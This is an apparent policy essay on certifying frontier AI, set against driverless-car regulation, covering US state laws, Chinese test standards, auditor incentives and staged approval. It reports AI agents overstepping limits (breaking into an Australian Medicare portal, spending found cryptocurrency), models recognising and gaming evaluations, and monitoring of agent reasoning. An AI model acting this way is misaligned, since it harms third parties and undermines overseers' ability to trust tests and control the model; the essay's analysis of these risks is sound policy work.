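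Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Counting such deception as an incident is sensible because it gives the state a warning before anyone is hurt.

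A company breaks SB 53 if it departs from its own framework, fails to make required reports, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. Suppose one company promises to release a model only if its filters stop 99% of test requests for help with weapons, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". The state's attorney general could enforce the first promise fairly easily but could hardly enforce the second, so a cautious lawyer might recommend the vaguer wording. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

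New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition. It would have been the only requirement in either state to limit how dangerous a released model could be, though courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable with no agreed way to measure them.

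### China, Britain and the US government

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document with pass marks, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The 2024 document requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

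The last limit corrects the flaw in AIR-Bench, which would give full marks to a model that refused everything. These rules show that a state can set numerical limits for a general-purpose chatbot. But much of the content they prohibit is political, so a good score partly measures censorship. Companies also compile their own question banks, which makes it easier to prepare a model for the test.

Britain has no general AI law and relies mostly on existing regulators. In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court overrides it.

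### What an outside review can certify

Outside assessment of the most advanced models still depends largely on developers' cooperation. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, for example, was voluntary.

The review supports a claim only about particular models at a particular time. When Anthropic trains a more capable model, METR's main reason for agreeing may no longer hold, and someone has to assess the risk again. Any safety case that relies on a model's inability to do harm has the same weakness.

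The reliability of a low-risk finding also depends on how well the assessment detects dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the assessment passes every safe model but also half of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the assessment detected nine in ten dangerous models, that chance would be about 1%. To certify a model, an assessor therefore needs evidence of how well its methods detect danger, for example from testing them on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

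The review was still useful because METR saw examples omitted from the public version of the report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR could only publish its criticism, whereas a notified body can refuse to issue a certificate.

### Who should do the certifying

A state agency has the clearest authority to refuse approval and does not depend on developers for business. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. The EU's arrangements suggest that capacity is also a problem. The AI Office is responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before release if they need outside assessment and are built on the developer's own general-purpose model, but the Omnibus requires the Commission to delegate this work to notified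 bodies.

Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers of advanced AI who choose to take part. A company certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would assess the whole company because its models change almost weekly. Frequent changes to software were also the FDA's reason for trying to appraise software firms.

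Competition might produce better methods, since nobody yet knows the best way to assess these models. But a developer also has reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the certifiers. The protection from lawsuits is harder to justify, because it would make developers less accountable for results once a certifier has approved their processes. If a certifier wrongly approves a company's safeguards and a criminal then uses the company's model to hurt someone, the victim may be unable to claim compensation from the company.

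In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose instead that the government set the outcomes private regulators must achieve and require AI companies to hire one of these regulators. The public would still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the system only works if the government can measure the outcomes.

There is good evidence that assessors are lenient with companies that choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These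 auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The EU's rules for AI follow this lesson only in part. A provider that needs a notified body can usually choose any of them, and pays for the assessment. It must declare that it has not applied to another notified body for the same assessment, which makes it harder to shop around. For systems under the AI Office, the provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it if the notified body performs badly. This is better because a notified body that wants more work has to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider.

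The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, and a government could rerun a certifier's tests on an AI model. But two honest assessors may disagree about whether a company's safety framework is adequate.

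## Does the car experience carry over to general-purpose AI?

Assessors can look up how often a driverless car company's cars crash, even if they disagree about its procedures. A driverless car has one task, defined operating conditions, a natural unit of exposure (the mile) and human drivers as a benchmark, and most of the harm it does comes in separate events. General-purpose AI models, and the software agents that developers build on them, have these features only in part.

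### What a chatbot has instead of miles

The same language model may draft a will, write code and advise someone about chest pain. Each use needs its own tests, and users keep finding new uses. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm depends on who uses a model and how, so tests of the model alone cannot prevent it. The essay also notes that car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even abuse that a contract forbids. By that standard, a developer whose terms of use rule out medical questions should still test the model's answers to them, because people will ask anyway.

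A taxi company can keep its cars inside one district and off the road in snow. Terms of use do not confine a chatbot this way, though a developer can limit which tools and accounts an agent can reach. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to NHTSA recommends that agencies define operating limits for AI systems and issue permits based on those limits. The article shows that even a car's conditions can change without anyone noticing. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's length from that of an ordinary bus.

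Exposure is harder to define for general-purpose AI than for cars. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If the average conversation has ten messages, its developer can report the same record as one failure per million messages. For an agent, one instruction may lead to a single search or to thousands of actions over several days.

Some tasks have a human benchmark. For example, a hospital can compare the accuracy of a program that reads X-rays with that of its radiologists. But no person answers questions on every subject for millions of people, so a chatbot as a whole has no human equivalent. For some kinds of misconduct, the human rate is close to zero. A human research assistant looking up medical spending would hardly ever break into a government website, which one of OpenAI's agents did in June 2026.

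Most crashes also happen at a known time and place, and someone usually reports the serious ones. But a chatbot can harm a person gradually. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay mentions users whose mental health suffered, and notes that long conversations can make a model's safety training less effective.

These gaps weaken certification by outcome the most, because a safety record requires a count of harms, a unit and a comparison. A regulator can still certify firm limits around a model or audit its developer's process, but it has few measured results to check that process against.

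### Models that recognise tests

A certificate based on tests is reliable only if the product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars behave differently during tests, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, could identify tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and often work out their exact purpose. In a larger study that year, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The best score is equivalent to telling a test from a real interaction about 83% of the time when shown one of each, or 95% for agents' work,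 compared with 50% for guessing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that such scores depend on how researchers word the question and which model wrote the transcript, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a detection rate of 45.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it was asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An inspector who counted only those mentions would have thought the newer model less aware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, also warns that a model's not mentioning a test is no evidence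 that it is unaware of it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of each of the six models it studied could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, though this does not prove that the models act on the difference.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of longer ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

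If those rates hold, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of episodes would have a measured failure rate of 36%, not far below the true 39%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 24%. But obvious dangers may both arouse suspicion and be easier to avoid, so models could fail less often when they suspect a test even if suspicion had no effect. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and should refuse, then carried out the task anyway.

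Training can make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, in which training reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated ordinary use of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and brought three measures of evaluation awareness to within 2.6 times their rates in real use, much closer than traditional tests did. But a simulation that closely matches ordinary use will include few of the rare, dangerous situations that safety tests are meant to create.

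Regulators should still take a failed test seriously, because a model that misbehaves when it may have detected the test is unlikely to behave better unobserved. A pass is much weaker evidence, so a regulator could accept it provisionally, require the developer to compare the test results with behaviour in real use, and withdraw the certificate if the two differ widely.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

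By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI systems misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

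Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another case in detail, drawing on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

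OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Its staff did not see the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have told the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

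A certificate issued at a model's release would not have covered any of this. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the breaches occurred during internal training and evaluation. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that six other cases OpenAI disclosed in September also involved unreleased models. Letting such a model use the live internet resembles testing an unapproved car on public roads, as Uber was doing in 2018. A certificate could have prevented the Medicare breach only if it had covered how OpenAI developed and tested its models.

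One possible design requirement is to block models from the live internet during training and evaluation, as OpenAI has since done. An inspector could check such a block without understanding the model. But agents would then have to practise on imitation websites, which may make tests easier to recognise.

Monitoring would probably have helped too. In both the hospital data and cryptocurrency cases, the models' written reasoning included doubts about whether they were acting properly. A monitor reading it at the time could have stopped them. OpenAI now monitors all its evaluation runs and all training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its work. Monitoring is difficult at scale, because a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 10,000 would raise 100,000 false alarms over a billion runs.

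A recall would have added little, since no customer had the agent, OpenAI could switch it off, and a recall cannot undo a break-in. A reporting deadline would have been more useful. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as California does for critical safety incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

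The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. These include considering mandatory, time-limited reports of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

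For now, the public record of AI agent incidents depends on which companies choose to disclose them. METR found 24 sufficiently detailed incidents in public sources for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Anthropic had published 21 of them and OpenAI the other three, and many descriptions were too brief to judge well. A company with no published incidents may have safer agents, or it may not have looked for incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers also keep information for investigators, who could use an agent's written reasoning to help identify causes.

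### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could stop its agent because the agent ran under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training, gives up that control because anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the robot tests, is an open-weight model.

When a car maker issues a recall, registration records show who owns each car, but nobody has a register of the copies of an open-weight model. Although the developer can release a corrected version and hosting companies can remove the old one, a criminal who wants the faulty version will keep it.

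A certificate for an open-weight model therefore has to remain valid for as long as copies exist, including copies that other people have modified. Testers need to find out what the model can do after someone has trained it to ignore its safeguards. Publishing the weights does make certification easier to check, because any laboratory can repeat the tests on exactly the same model, as it can with a car. That benefit justifies the risk of publication if the worst plausible harm is modest, but not if the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

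### When one failure could be catastrophic

Regulators changed the tests after the early airbag deaths. Learning from accidents in this way is tolerable when each failure harms a few people and engineers can correct the next design. It fails if the first serious accident could kill millions or leave people unable to regain control of an AI system.

A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. If a type of AI system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would have a 90% chance of causing none in a decade. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

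The opposing argument is that fear of imagined harms also causes harm. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills to support driverless cars. They do not claim that the bills would have prevented all these deaths, but they think earlier adoption would have saved many lives. They conclude that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance", for AI as well as for cars.

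They are right that delay can lead to deaths, and Waymo's injury record supports this for driverless cars. But they also write that clear evidence of the cars' safety already existed when the bills failed. Even by 2020, Waymo's cars had driven far too few miles without a driver to show this. The good results came later, from a gradual expansion in which any single crash could harm only a few people.

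For catastrophic risks, the dispute depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose that delaying an AI system by a year would lead to 10,000 deaths, perhaps by slowing medical research, but would remove a risk that the system kills ten million people. If that risk is one in 1,000, the expected deaths are equal with or without the delay. The delay is clearly worth it at a risk of one in 100 and clearly not at one in a million.

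Frazier and Thierer's objection identifies a real danger, because a regulator could use an unlimited fear to justify any restriction. A reasonable safeguard is to require anyone proposing a restriction to describe how the catastrophe would happen and which steps testers can check. Smaller incidents are also real-world results. An agent that breaks through access controls without being told to has not caused a catastrophe, but it has shown an ability and a tendency that could contribute to one.

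### Staged approval on the model of drug trials

London and Danks modelled their proposal for regulating driverless cars on drug regulation because doctors also have to use new treatments before anyone fully understands when they work. The three stages they propose could also apply to an AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

| Stage | Driverless car | Refund agent | What must be shown |
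|---|---|---|---|
| Early-phase testing | Simulations and closed tracks | Old and invented requests, with no access to real accounts | Where the system fails, and the conditions in which it should work |
| Transitional testing | Selected real conditions, from easy to difficult, under close control | Draft decisions that an employee must approve | That the system can work independently in those conditions |
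| Confirmatory testing | Ordinary roads, at first with engineers supervising | Refunds of up to $50, with staff checking a sample | That the system is reliable enough over an adequate period |

A car leaves transitional testing when its developer believes it is ready and the regulator agrees. After consulting the public, the regulator would set benchmarks such as hours driven without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate. It could keep a car off the market, demand confidential data from every stage and order changes after approval. For the refund agent, the benchmark might be the error rate of the shop's own staff. If that rate is 2%, about 150 correct decisions in a row would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent is no worse.

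Unlike patients in a drug trial, who give informed consent, other road users do not agree to take part in a test of driverless cars. London and Danks accept this objection but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that testing is more acceptable when an authority has the power to stop it. Services Australia had not consented to OpenAI's testing either, and no authority was monitoring that testing.

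Danks and others later developed the idea into "dynamic certification". *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that may at first fly only over rural areas in daylight. The regulator can allow flights at night or over towns if the drone performs well, and withdraw permission if its performance declines or new risks appear. Before each extension, testers gather evidence about "nearby" uses and create situations in which the system is likely to fail.

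It is fairly clear that flying at dusk is close to flying in daylight, but nobody knows which uses of a language model are close to each other, since even a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a dangerous answer. Bakirtzis and colleagues admit that regulators still lack many of the tools needed to measure uncertainty and interpret simulations. They warn that without these tools, dynamic certification could become "a mere regulatory checklist".

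They also accept that early rules may fail to prevent catastrophic losses and that regulators would then have to investigate and improve the rules. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A small trial limits the number of users, but one user may be enough to start one. A developer also cannot publish a model's weights in stages, except by first offering the model on its own servers.

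### Software that changes every week

London and Danks would reassess a system after any change to its hardware, software or intended conditions. Whether that is practical for weekly updates depends on how fast a company can collect evidence. It takes about 4.2 million miles of driving to show that a car with an injury rate 80% below that of human drivers is safer than they are. Waymo drove nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so its fleet could almost show this again for every weekly release. A company with 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 70 days to drive that far.

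Evidence accumulates even faster for a popular chatbot. If it handles a million conversations a day, it can reach the 30,000 harmless ones that would rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 in less than an hour. Finding out whether they were harmless takes longer, because bad advice may have no visible effect for months.

A practical compromise would be to match the reassessment to the change. The refund agent could receive small updates and keep its $50 limit, as long as staff continued to check a sample. If the developer replaced the underlying model or gave the agent access to customers' bank details, the agent would return to an earlier stage. Someone would still have to judge which updates are small, a problem that the UN's vehicle regulators have not solved either.

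### AI uses that resemble driving

The car model fits delivery robots, inspection drones and automated warehouse trucks well, because they do a defined job in places the operator chooses and people can count their collisions per mile or per hour. The model also fits a program that looks for one disease in medical scans, because people can compare its results with doctors' results and later diagnoses reveal many of its mistakes.

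An office agent can be a good fit if its developer restricts it enough. The refund agent may use the same general-purpose model as a chatbot, but the certificate would cover only the agent's refund decisions within its payment limit. A program that ranks job applicants fits less well. It has one task, and employers can compare it with human recruiters, but rejected applicants rarely find out when it makes a mistake. The fit is worst for a general assistant with free access to the internet and its user's accounts, because neither its tasks nor the people it could harm are known in advance.
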